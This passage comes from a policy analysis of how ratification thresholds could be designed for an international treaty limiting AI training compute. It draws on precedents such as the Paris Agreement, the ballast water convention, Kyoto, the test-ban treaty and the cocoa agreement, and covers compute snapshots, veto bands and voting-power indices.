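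The fixed table made it easy to follow the Paris Agreement's total. China and the United States joined in early September 2016 and together contributed 38 percentage points. Another 31 countries deposited their ratifications at a single event on 21 September, bringing the total to 60 countries and about 48 percent of emissions, according to the United Nations' *60 Countries accounting for close to 48 percent of emissions have joined* (2016). Fourteen other parties promised to join that year. India's ratification on 2 October raised the total to 51.89 percent, according to the research institute IISD (2016).

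On 5 October, the EU ratified along with seven of its member states, Canada, Bolivia and Nepal (United Nations, *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016*, 2016). By IISD's count, this raised the total to 58.82 percent. Without the 4.57 points from the seven member states, the total would have been 54.25 percent, just under the threshold.

The depositary of the Paris Agreement had nothing to investigate. The United Nations' *Entry into Force* (2016), a notice of a few lines, announced that states had met the conditions on 5 October and that the agreement would take effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

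### The ballast water recount

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and discharge it elsewhere, often with living organisms in it. A North American comb jelly carried this way contributed to the collapse of Black Sea fisheries. The Ballast Water Management Convention, which governments adopted at IMO in 2004, requires ships to treat or manage the water. The convention was to enter into force twelve months after ratification by at least 30 states that together had 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage.

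The ratifying states' fleets and the world fleet both kept changing as owners bought, scrapped and re-registered ships, so the ratifying states' share could fall even though none of them withdrew. IMO gets its figures from a commercial data company, IHS Maritime & Trade, normally twice a year. It uses the 31 December figures for treaties and the 30 June figures to set its members' financial contributions.

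Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November 2015, which brought the number of states to 47. On 16 December IMO sent its members the tonnage figures for their contributions. By these figures, the convention might have very narrowly passed 35 percent, but IMO (2015) explained that some of the data were unverified because the deadlines for setting contributions left too little time to check them. Some ratifying states had also gained tonnage since June, and others had lost it.

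Koji Sekimizu, IMO's Secretary-General, therefore asked for a check of every fleet as it stood when the three countries ratified. If their ratifications had brought the total above the threshold, the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016. Shipowners could not find out for the rest of the year whether that date would apply.

The ratifications had not brought in enough tonnage to trigger entry into force. In January, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* put the 47 states at no more than 34.56 percent. Navigator Magazine's *Verification of tonnage figures for BWM Convention completed* (2016) gives the final figure as 34.35 percent, based on verified data for 31 December 2015.

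The total then crept upwards over the next few months:

| Date in 2016 | Event | States | Share of world tonnage (%) |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| February | IMO completes the recount | 47 | 34.35 |
| Early March | Belgium joins | 48 | 34.82 |
| 10 June | Peru joins | 51 | 34.87 |
| 8 September | Finland joins | 52 | 35.14 |
| 19 October | Panama joins | 53 | 53.28 |

The percentage after Belgium's accession used tonnage data from the end of February (IMO, 2016). The total could also fall between ratifications. An IMO official said a review had cut it by 0.03 points between March and April, according to WPL Group's *Will Finland Tip the Ballast Water Convention Ratification Scales?* (2016). A cut of that size mattered because IMO put the total at 34.87 percent in June, and Finland, the next country likely to join, had only about 0.14 percent of world tonnage. If a few large ships had changed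 flags, Finland's accession could have been too small to meet the threshold.

After the false alarm, IMO began recalculating the shares every month, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Ballast water convention poised for adoption…again*. When Finland joined on 8 September, IMO (2016) announced a total of 35.1441 percent. The convention entered into force exactly a year later.

The September total was about 0.13 points higher than the sum of 34.87 and Finland's 0.14, presumably because the other states' fleets had changed. If Finland's share really was 0.14 percent, the other 51 states had already reached 35.00 percent when it joined. Finland's figure is only approximate, so this is not certain. But a group can evidently pass a running threshold without any new ratification, and a clause of this kind should specify whether that brings the treaty into force.

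Six weeks later Panama, which had about 18 percent of world tonnage, raised the total to 53.28 percent (IMO, 2016). The recount over fractions of a percentage point therefore affected only the date the convention took effect, which would have been about nine and a half months earlier if IMO had accepted the unverified figures.

IMO had ship registers and a professional data supplier whose figures the member states could check, but it still needed until January to establish that the November ratifications had not been enough. If the running total of compute were close to the threshold, governments could be unsure for much longer whether a training limit was about to bind them.

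### How fast a snapshot of compute ages

If the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a snapshot covers a rapidly shrinking share of it. After t years, the chips it counted provide 1/3.3ᵗ of the total, even if all of them are still running.

| Time since the snapshot | Original stock as a share of the current one (%) |
| --- | ---: |
| 6 months | 55 |
| 1 year | 30 |
| 2 years | 9 |
| 3 years | 2.8 |

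If a treaty entered into force as quickly as the Paris Agreement, its reference-year snapshot would by then cover about a third of the world's chips, measured by computing power. If it took as long as the Kyoto Protocol, the snapshot would cover about 0.02 percent. Even if the stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales recently have, the snapshot would cover 6.4 percent after three years.

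A compute-weighted threshold depends on each state's share of total compute, so a ten-year-old table would still give the right percentages if every state's stock had grown 3.3-fold. The percentages become inaccurate when some states build faster than others.

In the following example, the treaty requires ratification by countries that hold 60 percent of world compute. Countries A, B and C intend to ratify, and D does not. Compute stocks in A, B and C triple every year, while D's grows 3.8-fold, so the world total grows about 3.3-fold.

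| State | Share at adoption (%) | Share after one year (%) | Share after two years (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A | 40.0 | 36.4 | 32.7 |
| B | 15.0 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| C | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| D | 37.0 | 42.7 | 48.5 |
| **A, B and C together** | **63.0** | **57.3** | **51.5** |

A and B ratify within weeks. C's parliament takes a year, and when C deposits its ratification, the three states have only 57.3 percent of the compute. They had enough when negotiators adopted the treaty, but under a running total it doesn't enter into force.

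The arithmetic is simpler with the ratio of the ratifying states' compute to everyone else's. At adoption this ratio is 63/37, or 1.70, and a 60 percent threshold requires 1.5. If the ratifiers' stock grows by a factor g each year and the outsiders' by a factor h, the ratio after t years is 1.70 × (g/h)ᵗ. With g at 3 and h at 3.8, the ratio falls by about a fifth a year and drops below 1.5 after roughly six and a half months, so C's parliament would have had to finish by then.

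The difference in growth rates is plausible. The five largest American owners raised their share of world compute from 63 to 71 percent in under two years. Their compute therefore grew by a little over 20 percent a year relative to everyone else's, compared with about 27 percent for D in the example. However, shares by location may change more slowly than shares by ownership, because these companies also build abroad.

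In the example, the three states lose about half a percentage point a month, whereas the drop that worried supporters of the ballast water convention was 0.03 percentage points.

### Certainty, relevance and the incentive to build

The argument for updating shares is that the threshold should ensure the treaty covers enough compute when it takes effect. If A, B and C were willing to limit their training only because they expected the treaty to cover 60 percent of world compute, a snapshot would bind them when the treaty covered 57.3 percent, and coverage would fall to 51.5 percent a year later. A running total would prevent the treaty from starting below 60 percent, but it would not stop coverage from declining afterward.

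On the other hand, a government deciding whether to ratify wants to know what effect ratifying will have. Under the Paris table, India could tell that it would add 4.10 percentage points whether it ratified in 2016 or 2020. Under a running total, C cannot know whether its ratification will bring the treaty into force. Its parliament may reasonably put off a difficult vote until it finds out, and that delay makes the threshold harder to reach.

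Running shares also give states a reason to build more compute. Suppose a treaty has an 80 percent threshold and a reluctant state has 3.6 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. The others hold 82 percent and can bring the treaty into force without it. If the state buys slightly more than half a million more, its share passes 20 percent and it can block the treaty alone. At $20,000 each, these would cost about $10 billion, and the state would still have the chips. It would keep its veto as long as its compute then grew as fast as everyone else's.

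This might not change behaviour much, because governments and companies already want more chips for commercial and military reasons and often cannot get as many as they would like. Extra weight in a treaty clause would probably be a minor consideration for most of them. It might matter more to a government that was already close to a veto and could redirect a chip order or build a data centre sooner.

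A more serious problem, at least for a treaty meant to slow AI development, is that running shares penalize states that show restraint early. If A, B and C acted in the spirit of the treaty and let their stocks only double in the first year while D's grew 3.8-fold, their combined share would be 47.3 percent instead of 57.3. Their restraint would leave the treaty further from its threshold, so they would do better to keep building until it took effect, which is the race the treaty is supposed to stop.

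A snapshot keeps governments from stocking up on compute only if its date is a surprise or has already passed. If negotiators announced in January that they would measure compute in December, every government would have eleven months to buy more. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, took the safer approach of using 1986 data, and a similarly recent past date would suit compute. Later purchases would then not count, though states could still misreport what they had on that date.

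### Combining the rules

Drafters could use a snapshot that expires, perhaps after twelve months, when a new table would replace it. States would then have a deadline, and early ratifiers would know roughly how inaccurate the shares could become before the next update. But D would have a reason to stall until the expiry date, particularly if it had lobbied C's government and needed to delay the vote by only a few more weeks. If the clause didn't provide for the next table, the expiry could also stop the treaty from ever taking effect.

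Annual tables solve that last problem by replacing the shares on a fixed schedule. However, each new table has to wait for that year's data, as with the yearly reports under the hazardous cargo protocol. For compute, the old table should stay in use until the new one is ready, so that a state cannot stop the process by withholding a report.

A multi-year average would smooth out sudden purchases, but how much depends on what drafters average. If they add up each state's compute over three years and the stock grows 3.3-fold annually, the latest year makes up 72 percent of the total and the earliest only 7 percent, so the result is close to using the latest year alone. If they average each state's percentage shares, all three years count equally. A state whose share was 10 percent for two years and then jumped to 25 percent would get about 21 percent under the first method and 15 percent under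 the second.

According to IMO, the recycling condition in the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling counts states' maximum annual volume over the preceding ten years. This suits an industry that rises and falls, because one bad year doesn't reduce a country's weight. A compute clause would gain almost nothing from the same rule, since the highest figure for a fast-growing stock of chips is nearly always the most recent one.

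The example with A, B, C and D compares the rules when C ratifies at different times. The figures are the share that would count towards the 60 percent threshold. The average assumes that the same growth rates applied in the two years before adoption.

| Dating rule | C ratifies after 6 months (%) | After 10 months (%) | After 14 months (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Snapshot at adoption | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
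| Running total | 60.2 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Annual table, or a snapshot replaced after 12 months | 63.0 | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| Average of the last three annual shares | 68.2 | 68.2 | 62.9 |

The average is the most favourable to the ratifying states here because it still includes years when D was smaller. Using the average discourages last-minute building, but it would let the treaty start after 14 months, with actual coverage at 56.4 percent. If the ratifying states were growing faster, the average would understate their share instead.

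An annual table is probably the best compromise for compute. Every government would know the shares for a year at a time, and the figures would never be so old that most of them no longer matched where the chips were. There would still be some incentive to build before each measuring date. Drafters could reduce it by having the panel pick a day at random from the previous year and measure the stock of chips on that day, provided that sales and installation records were good enough to reconstruct it.

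Any rule that updates the shares should also include a latch, so that once the ratifying states meet the threshold, it stays met. If A, B and C passed 60 percent in month six and the treaty had a one-year waiting period, their share would fall below 60 percent again before the treaty took effect. Without a latch, companies could spend that year preparing for limits that never took effect, and D could block a treaty among its rivals by building quickly during the wait. The latch does not settle what should happen if members leave after entry into force.

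The threshold should count as permanently met only on certified figures, after the period for objections has ended. Had the IMO treated its December 2015 data as final, the ballast water convention would have been set to enter into force with less than 35 percent of world tonnage. Panama's accession, which added another 18 percent, would have made up the shortfall before the convention took effect. A compute treaty could not count on this, because there may be no state with a comparable share that is about to join.

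## Vetoes and pivotal ratifiers when compute is concentrated

The United States has so much of the world's AI compute that it would dominate most compute-weighted clauses. If it has 72 percent, China 10 percent and all other states 18 percent, roughly as Epoch AI estimates from customs records, the United States could meet a 55 percent threshold like Kyoto's by itself. The other countries, with 28 percent between them, could not meet it without the United States.

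### Two rules and the bands they create

Let w be a state's share of compute and q the threshold. The state can meet the weighted test alone if w ≥ q. It has a veto if the other states together fall short, that is, if 1 − w < q.

With 72 percent of compute, the United States can meet any threshold up to 72 percent by itself and has a veto at any threshold above 28 percent. China, with 10 percent, has a veto only at thresholds above 90 percent. If the threshold is 55 percent, American ratification is enough to meet it, while all other states together reach only 28 percent. A treaty needs at least two parties, so one more state would have to ratify, but that state might not own any AI chips.

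A state with share w of the total can be both necessary and sufficient to meet a threshold q only if 1 − w < q ≤ w, which requires w to be more than half. No country had that large a share under Kyoto, where the largest was 36.1 percent.

Epoch AI's catalogue of clusters gives somewhat different shares: about 75 percent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else. The table compares the two sets. Each band includes its upper limit but not its lower one.

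| What meets the weighted test | Shares of 72, 10 and 18 | Shares of 75, 15 and 10 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| The US alone, or enough other states without it | up to 28% | up to 25% |
| The US alone, and no group without it | 28–72% | 25–75% |
| The US with either China or enough smaller holders | 72–82% | 75–85% |
| The US with most smaller holders, or with China and some of them | 82–90% | – |
| The US and China, with nobody else needed | – | 85–90% |
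| The US, China and some smaller holders | above 90% | above 90% |

The main difference between the two sets of shares is at thresholds between 85 and 90 percent. With the cluster shares, a threshold in this range requires ratification by both large powers and nobody else, which is probably what many supporters of a weighted clause intend. No threshold does this with the customs shares, because the two countries together have only 82 percent and China has no veto until the threshold passes 90.

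In general, such a band exists only if the second-largest holder has more compute than all the smaller holders combined. China meets this requirement when it has 15 percent and the smaller holders have 10, but not when it has 10 percent and they have 18. No drafting can avoid this requirement if the clause has only one threshold and uses unadjusted shares.

China's position has also been unstable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives it about 20 percent of recorded performance at the start of 2019, 40 percent at the start of 2022 and 15 percent in March 2025. The threshold above which China would have had a veto therefore fell from 80 to 60 percent and then rose to 85. The researchers were unsure whether the peak was real because they had data on few systems. Given the uncertainty about smuggled chips, that threshold could now be between 85.5 and 92 percent, so drafters who wanted to be confident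 of a Chinese veto would need to set the ratification threshold at about 93 percent.

### Who else gains a veto above 90 percent

A high threshold also gives smaller compute holders a veto. Any state or group can block a treaty if its share of world compute exceeds 100 percent minus the threshold, which is 9 percent for a 91 percent threshold and 4 percent for a 96 percent threshold.

Estimates of how the remaining 18 percent divides are poor. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025) puts the European Union at 4.8 percent of high-end AI compute. The Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) gives the capacity of known clusters in several countries. If the whole 18 percent were divided in proportion to that capacity, Germany would have about 1.7 percent of world compute, Japan 1.3, France 1.1, Italy 0.8 and the United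 Kingdom 0.5. About 70 percent of that 18 percent falls under "Other", so the data may not name the largest holders after China.

Europe's share could also be lower. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy write in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. They found no publicly known major concentrations of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

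The following split is therefore only a guess that fits the total. It treats the EU as one holder.

| Holder | Share of world compute (%) | Has a veto if the threshold is above (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| United States | 72 | 28 |
| China | 10 | 90 |
| European Union | 5 | 95 |
| Malaysia | 3 | 97 |
| Japan | 2 | 98 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 98 |
| Six other states | 1 each | 99 |

At a threshold of 91 percent, only the United States and China have individual vetoes, but the EU, Malaysia and Japan could block the treaty together. At 93 percent, the EU and Malaysia could block it without Japan. The number of individual vetoes rises from two at 95 percent to six at 99 percent. If each veto holder had an independent 90 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would fall from 81 percent with two veto holders to 53 percent with six.

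New data centres could change which parties hold a veto, though less than the announcements suggest. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2031. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, if completed, would be only 1.4 percent of that. Europe could make more difference if it acted as one party. In the forecast's optimistic scenario for Europe, it has 15 percent of the world total by 2031, measured by power, and China has about 13.5 percent, so Europe would get a veto at a lower threshold than China would.

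### Two ways to measure voting power

A state may have influence without holding a veto, and even a large share does not guarantee influence. Le Tensorer and Merlin, in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, illustrate this with three shareholders who decide by majority. If they own 51, 48 and 1 percent, the largest shareholder decides everything. If they own 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two can form a majority, so all three have equal power.

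Two standard indices measure this. The Shapley–Shubik index counts how often each player is pivotal, meaning that it carries the total over the threshold, across all the orders in which the players could join. The Banzhaf index does not depend on order. It counts how often each player is critical to a group large enough to win, meaning that the group would lose without it.

Both are easy to calculate by hand for a threshold of 75 percent, if all the smaller holders act as one bloc with 18 percent. Three players can ratify in six orders:

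| Order of ratification | Running total (%) | Pivotal ratifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, China, bloc | 72, 82 | China |
| US, bloc, China | 72, 90 | Bloc |
| China, US, bloc | 10, 82 | US |
| China, bloc, US | 10, 28, 100 | US |
| Bloc, US, China | 18, 90 | US |
| Bloc, China, US | 18, 28, 100 | US |

The United States is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 67 percent. China and the bloc have 17 percent each, although the bloc has almost twice as much compute as China.

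Three groups meet the threshold: the United States with China, the United States with the bloc, and all three together. The United States is critical in all of them, while China and the bloc are each critical only when the other is absent. The United States therefore has three of the five critical positions, for a Banzhaf index of 60 percent, and China and the bloc have 20 percent each.

The results depend heavily on whether the smaller holders act together. The next table gives the Shapley–Shubik index when they form a bloc and when they act as 18 separate states with 1 percent each.

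| Threshold | Smaller holders | US (%) | China (%) | Smaller holders in total (%) |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 75% | One bloc | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 18 states | 85.8 | 1.6 | 12.6 |
| 85% | One bloc | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| 85% | 18 states | 53.9 | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| 95% | One bloc | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 18 states | 26.1 | 26.1 | 47.9 |

At an 85 percent threshold, China has no power against a united bloc, because the United States and China together fall short, while the United States and the bloc can reach the threshold without China. If the bloc breaks up, China becomes pivotal whenever the United States and three to twelve small states have ratified before it.

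Kyoto's clause shows a similar effect. In Le Tensorer and Merlin's analysis, the United States has 35 percent of the emissions but 51 percent of the Banzhaf power, which falls to 41 percent if the EU acts as a single party. Wagner and Höhne (2001), in *Influence of national governments for or against the entry into force*, likewise found that the United States had more power than its emissions suggested and every other industrialised country had less. Le Tensorer and Merlin's data understate the emissions of the Netherlands and three other countries, listing them at about a tenth of the figures in Kyoto's official table, but correcting this would add only about 2.5 percent to the total.

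Equal index values can also be misleading. When Le Tensorer and Merlin modelled a climate treaty with worldwide emissions weights, raising the threshold from 55 to 65 percent cut the American share of Banzhaf power from 23 to 17 percent. Yet the proportion of winning groups that needed the United States rose from 90 to 99.8 percent. Power became more equal because more countries could block the treaty, which also made it harder to bring into force.

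### What the indices leave out

The Shapley–Shubik index treats all orders of ratification as equally likely, and the Banzhaf index treats all groups of ratifiers as equally likely. In practice, the order depends partly on how much each government wants the treaty, so reluctant states tend to ratify last and are more likely to be pivotal. Le Tensorer and Merlin's calculation gives Russia only 9 percent of the power under Kyoto, little more than half its share of emissions. Once the United States had refused to ratify, however, the protocol could not enter into force without Russia, and an index calculated in 1997 would not have reflected that veto.

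A pivotal ratifier also has little leverage if another state could take its place. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent of compute and the United States has ratified along with twelve states that have 1 percent each, for a total of 84. China or any one of the six remaining small states could then meet the threshold by ratifying, so none of them can demand much. If all six small states refused, only China could meet it, and China could ask for more.

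The indices also don't measure how much a state wants the treaty. A veto holder that would lose badly from an unrestricted race has less leverage than one that could tolerate it, even if both have the same weight. Ratification differs from a single vote because a state that refuses this year can ratify later, when its rivals have committed.

### Changing the weights

Drafters who dislike these bands can change how much each state's compute counts. Four versions of the weighted test, using the illustrative split above, give these results:

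| Weighting | US weight (%) | China's weight (%) | US veto above (%) | China's veto above (%) | Least compute covered when a 55% threshold is met (%) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Actual shares | 72.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 | 90.0 | 72 |
| No state counts for more than 25 points | 47.2 | 18.9 | 52.8 | 81.1 | 77 |
| Square roots of the shares | 34.7 | 12.9 | 65.3 | 87.1 | 23 |
| US left out of the total | 0.0 | 35.7 | none | 64.3 | 16 |

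The 25-point cap works best with a ratification threshold of 55 percent. The United States keeps its veto but needs partners with at least 4.15 percent of world compute, such as China or the EU. The result is sensitive to the exact cap. A cap of 23 points preserves the American veto, while a cap of 22 allows the rest of the world to bring the treaty into force with 28 percent of actual compute. The clause must also recalculate the total after applying the cap. With a cap of 25, all states together have only 53 points, so they could never reach 55 percent of the original 100.

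Another advantage of a cap is that a country above it gains no weight by buying more chips. But a cap doesn't produce a threshold that requires the United States and China alone, because China still has less weight than the smaller holders combined.

Under square-root weighting, a state with 100 times as much compute as another gets only ten times the weight. The idea comes from the theory of voting in unions of states, where the chance that one citizen's vote decides a national election falls roughly with the square root of the population. Weighting states by the square root of their population therefore gives citizens of large and small states about equal influence. This justification doesn't carry over to compute because it depends on citizens voting within each state.

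Square-root weighting also works poorly in practice. At a 55 percent threshold, China and the smaller holders could bring the treaty into force without the United States or the EU, though they hold only 23 percent of world compute. A bloc also gets more weight if its members join separately. The EU, with 5 percent of compute, has 9 percent of the weight as one party, but five member states with 1 percent of compute each would have 18 percent between them.

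Leaving the largest holder out of the total means China needs a much smaller share of all compute to have a veto. If the threshold were 65 percent of non-American compute, China would have a veto and no smaller holder would. American compute would not count toward the threshold, so the clause would have to require ratification by the United States separately. With that requirement, the condition is almost the same as a threshold of 90.2 percent of all compute, which is the American 72 percent plus 65 percent of the remaining 28.

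Leaving the United States out of the calculation has an advantage when its share grows. If that share rises to 78 percent and the other states keep their relative sizes, China has 7.9 percent of total compute and loses its veto over an ordinary 91 percent threshold. It still has 35.7 percent of non-American compute, so it keeps its veto over a threshold based on that compute alone.

Separate thresholds for separate groups give drafters more control over which states have a veto. Drafters could put the United States and China in one group and require ratification by states holding 90 percent of that group's compute. The United States has 88 percent of it and China has 12 percent, so both would have to ratify. If the clause also required a quarter of all other states' compute, the EU or a few smaller holders could meet that requirement, and none of them would have a veto. The treaty could then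 enter into force once states holding 87 percent of the world's compute had ratified. A single threshold of 87 percent would not give China a veto, because the United States and most of the smaller holders could reach it without China.

Somebody would still have to decide which states belong in the first group. If it included every state with at least 9 percent of world compute, a low estimate of smuggling could leave China out. Defining a group only so that it contains two countries is also little different from naming them.

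Adding a count threshold of 20 ratifications to a 55 percent compute threshold would stop the United States from bringing the treaty into force alone, without giving any state a new veto. But the other 19 ratifications could all come from countries without data centres, and China could stay out. A stricter rule would count only states with at least 1 percent of compute. Twelve states in the example qualify, and requiring six of them to ratify would bring the minimum share of compute covered to 77 percent.

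### Vetoes as protection and as leverage

For a training limit, one purpose of the ratification clause can be to give the main compute holders a veto. A rival's veto assures a state that it will not be bound while the rival remains free. The state doesn't need its own veto to avoid a treaty it dislikes, because it can refuse to ratify. If the agreement cannot enter into force without both the United States and China, each has this assurance about the other. Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without both countries, which is an argument for giving them that assurance.

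A 55 percent threshold could also keep China and the United States from being bound without each other, as a threshold above 90 percent would. China could safely ratify first, since the treaty would not start without the United States, and the United States could wait until China had ratified. But the United States would then control the date on which China's obligations began. It could finish a large training run, or wait for a moment when the limit would hurt China more, before depositing its ratification.

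Europeans worried about when Russia would ratify the Kyoto Protocol. *Keeping major players onside will be key to making success of Kyoto*, a 2002 article, described Russian ratification as a "sword of Damocles" over the EU. Russia could ratify at any time over the following decade, which would suddenly legally oblige every earlier ratifier to meet its target. For AI, a waiting period after the last ratification would give governments some warning, but the pivotal ratifier would still choose when it began.

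The case against vetoes is that a state holding one can demand something in return for ratifying. In the earlier five-state example of minimum participation, state A has 40 percent of compute and gains 20 units if everyone joins, while the other four gain 180 units between them. If the threshold makes A indispensable, A could demand a large part of those 180 units, perhaps as looser limits, cheaper chips or trade concessions. The threat works only if the others believe A would give up its own 20 units, so A has a reason to appear less interested in the agreement than it is.

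Russia's behaviour before it ratified Kyoto fits this account, though it does not prove it. According to *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*, Russian officials contradicted one another about ratification over 18 months, when more than 120 countries had already ratified. The contradictions could have been a bargaining tactic or an honest disagreement between ministries.

A state may not need a veto to win concessions, either. McLean and Stone's study of bargaining over the Kyoto Protocol found that European countries offered most of the participants selective incentives, such as EU accession. One of their case studies is Poland, which had about 3 percent of the relevant emissions and no veto. They also found that the outcomes of bargaining over the protocol did not affect ratification. If that is right, weaker treaty terms may be a poor way to secure a reluctant state's participation, and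 a government seeking China's ratification of an AI treaty might do better to offer something outside the text, such as looser chip export controls. Looser controls, however, would add to the compute the treaty was trying to limit.

Giving the United States and China a veto each is probably worth the risk for a training limit, because a treaty missing either one would leave too much compute outside it. Giving six countries vetoes would be much harder to justify. The United States and China could reduce each other's leverage by depositing their ratifications on the same day, so that neither had to commit first. Once both had ratified, a threshold of 91 percent would require the smaller holders to supply 9 of their 18 points, and none of them alone could hold up the treaty.

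## Backup rules and alternatives to a weighted threshold

Negotiators who want an AI treaty to wait for the United States and China can name both as required states. The best-known treaty with a list of required states is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 states have joined, but nine of the 44 required states have not.

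### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

The negotiators mainly cared about eight states that they thought could carry out a nuclear test: the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a disarmament institute's history of the talks, describes the search for a criterion that would cover all eight without singling them out. Britain suggested a formula based on which states had no legal obligation to forgo nuclear weapons, but India, China and Israel objected that it singled them out. Britain then proposed requiring ratification by the 37 countries that were to host the main monitoring stations or laboratories. India responded by withdrawing its facilities from the monitoring network.

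The final criterion was reactors, which India could not withdraw. Annex 2, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), lists the states that met two conditions:

- They belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996 and took part in its session that year.
- They appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power reactors (April 1996) or research reactors (December 1995).

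The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which the Arms Control Association says it did to "mirror" the American position. Six of these nine are among the original eight, so a list of only those eight would have failed too. The other three, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, got a veto because they had reactors. Bangladesh got one for the same reason, and told the conference that it was too poor to ratify without first doing "budgetary arithmetic".

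The list is also very hard to change, because the treaty allows amendments only after it has entered into force, by which time the list would no longer matter.

Nuclear testing has nearly stopped anyway, with fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty doesn't explain all of this decline, because the United States had already given up full-scale testing in 1992. An AI treaty would be less likely to work without entering into force, since companies earn money from training better models and probably wouldn't stop for a non-binding treaty.

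### Naming states, counting them or starting with two

A named list needs no chip data, so nobody has to estimate how many chips smugglers took to China, and every government knows from the start who has a veto. A list can also require ratification by the United States and China and no other state. A single weighted threshold can't do this at their estimated compute shares of 72 and 10 percent, even with a cap on the largest state's weight.

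The main drawback of a list is that every state on it must ratify, whereas under a weighted threshold Japan's ratification can make up for the absence of the United Arab Emirates. The chance that every listed state ratifies falls quickly as the list grows. If drafters listed all 33 countries that have cloud regions with AI chips to disguise their interest in two of them, and each country had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 51 percent.

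A list also goes out of date. China's recorded share of compute has swung widely, and another country could overtake China while governments are still ratifying. A short list should probably come with a way to revise it before the agreement enters into force.

Governments may take offense at being named, as India's did, but privileges such as the council seats in the draft by Scher and colleagues could reduce their objections.

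A plain count is even simpler than a list. India and Australia preferred one for the test ban, following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 ratifications. Iran proposed any 65 of the 68 states with reactors, but other delegates pointed out that the three left out could be nuclear powers. A count would have the same flaw for a training limit. The United States favoured 40 ratifications plus those of the five declared nuclear powers. A similar rule that named two states instead of five would suit AI better than a plain count.

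The United States and China could also conclude a bilateral agreement and open it to other countries later. It would bind both governments at the same time and, on the customs-based estimates, cover 82 percent of world compute from the first day. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to lead a coalition in roughly this way, attracting others with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, or using sanctions where necessary. They estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up with the two countries in perhaps a couple of years.

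That leaves some time to recruit other countries, though companies could start moving chips to them immediately. Later members would also have to accept a text they had not helped write. Under a weighted threshold above 82 percent, the United States and China would need some smaller compute holders from the start and would have to listen to them. Whether that is an advantage depends on how urgent the limit is, since the bilateral route would probably be faster if both large powers wanted one soon.

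### How the cocoa agreement started without its second-largest exporter

Any of these rules can leave willing states waiting indefinitely, so some treaties include a backup. The United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981), which tried to stabilise cocoa prices by buying and selling from a buffer stock, is a useful example because it had weighted thresholds on both sides of the market. Article 66 required ratification by:

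- at least five exporting countries with at least 80 percent of exports
- importing countries with at least 70 percent of imports

Annexes fixed each country's share, using a four-year average for exports and a three-year average for imports. The export table covered only the nine countries that exported at least 10,000 tonnes of bulk cocoa a year, and these were the four largest:

| Exporter | Share of exports (%) | Most the others could reach (%) | Veto at 80%? |
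| --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Ghana | 26.35 | 73.65 | yes |
| Ivory Coast | 22.52 | 77.48 | yes |
| Brazil | 19.93 | 80.07 | no |
| Nigeria | 16.87 | 83.13 | no |

Brazil fell short of a veto by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ivory Coast had a veto and did not sign. The United States did not sign either, but it accounted for 22.54 percent of imports, so the other importers could still reach 70 percent.

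Article 66 had two backup rules. The first let the agreement start provisionally if the same shares were reached by counting governments that had promised to apply it before ratifying. Most of the eventual members used this rule, which helped where parliaments were slow to ratify, but it could not make up for Ivory Coast's absence. If the thresholds were still unmet on 31 May 1981, the second rule required the UN Secretary-General to call a meeting of the governments that had ratified or made that promise, and they could put the agreement into force "among themselves in whole or in part".

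They met and decided this on 30 June, according to the United Nations' *Accord international de 1980 sur le cacao*. The agreement took effect provisionally on 1 August 1981, less than nine months after its adoption, and lasted until September 1986.

The agreement had a poor start. *International cocoa agreements*, by Herrmann, Burger and Smit, describes a surplus of about 135,000 tonnes in the 1981–82 season and prices consistently below the level the agreement was supposed to defend. It attributes this to a world recession, a strong dollar and high interest rates. The absence of an exporter with more than a fifth of the trade probably made matters worse, but it would be wrong to blame the backup rule for the whole failure.

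Governments used a similar backup rule again for the 1994 tropical timber agreement. It missed its deadline for taking effect because the countries that had joined held too small a weighted share, although there were 18 producers and 17 consumers and the agreement needed only 12 and 16. The two large absentees were the United States, with nearly a third of imports, and Brazil, with a third of exports, according to SUNS's *Meet to Decide on ITTA Entry* (1996). The agreement started provisionally in January 1997 and continued until December 2011, according to the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* record. In 2003, governments also put a new cocoa agreement into force provisionally among six producing countries, according to the United Nations' *Decision of the Meeting Convened pursuant to Article 58, Paragraph 3* (2003).

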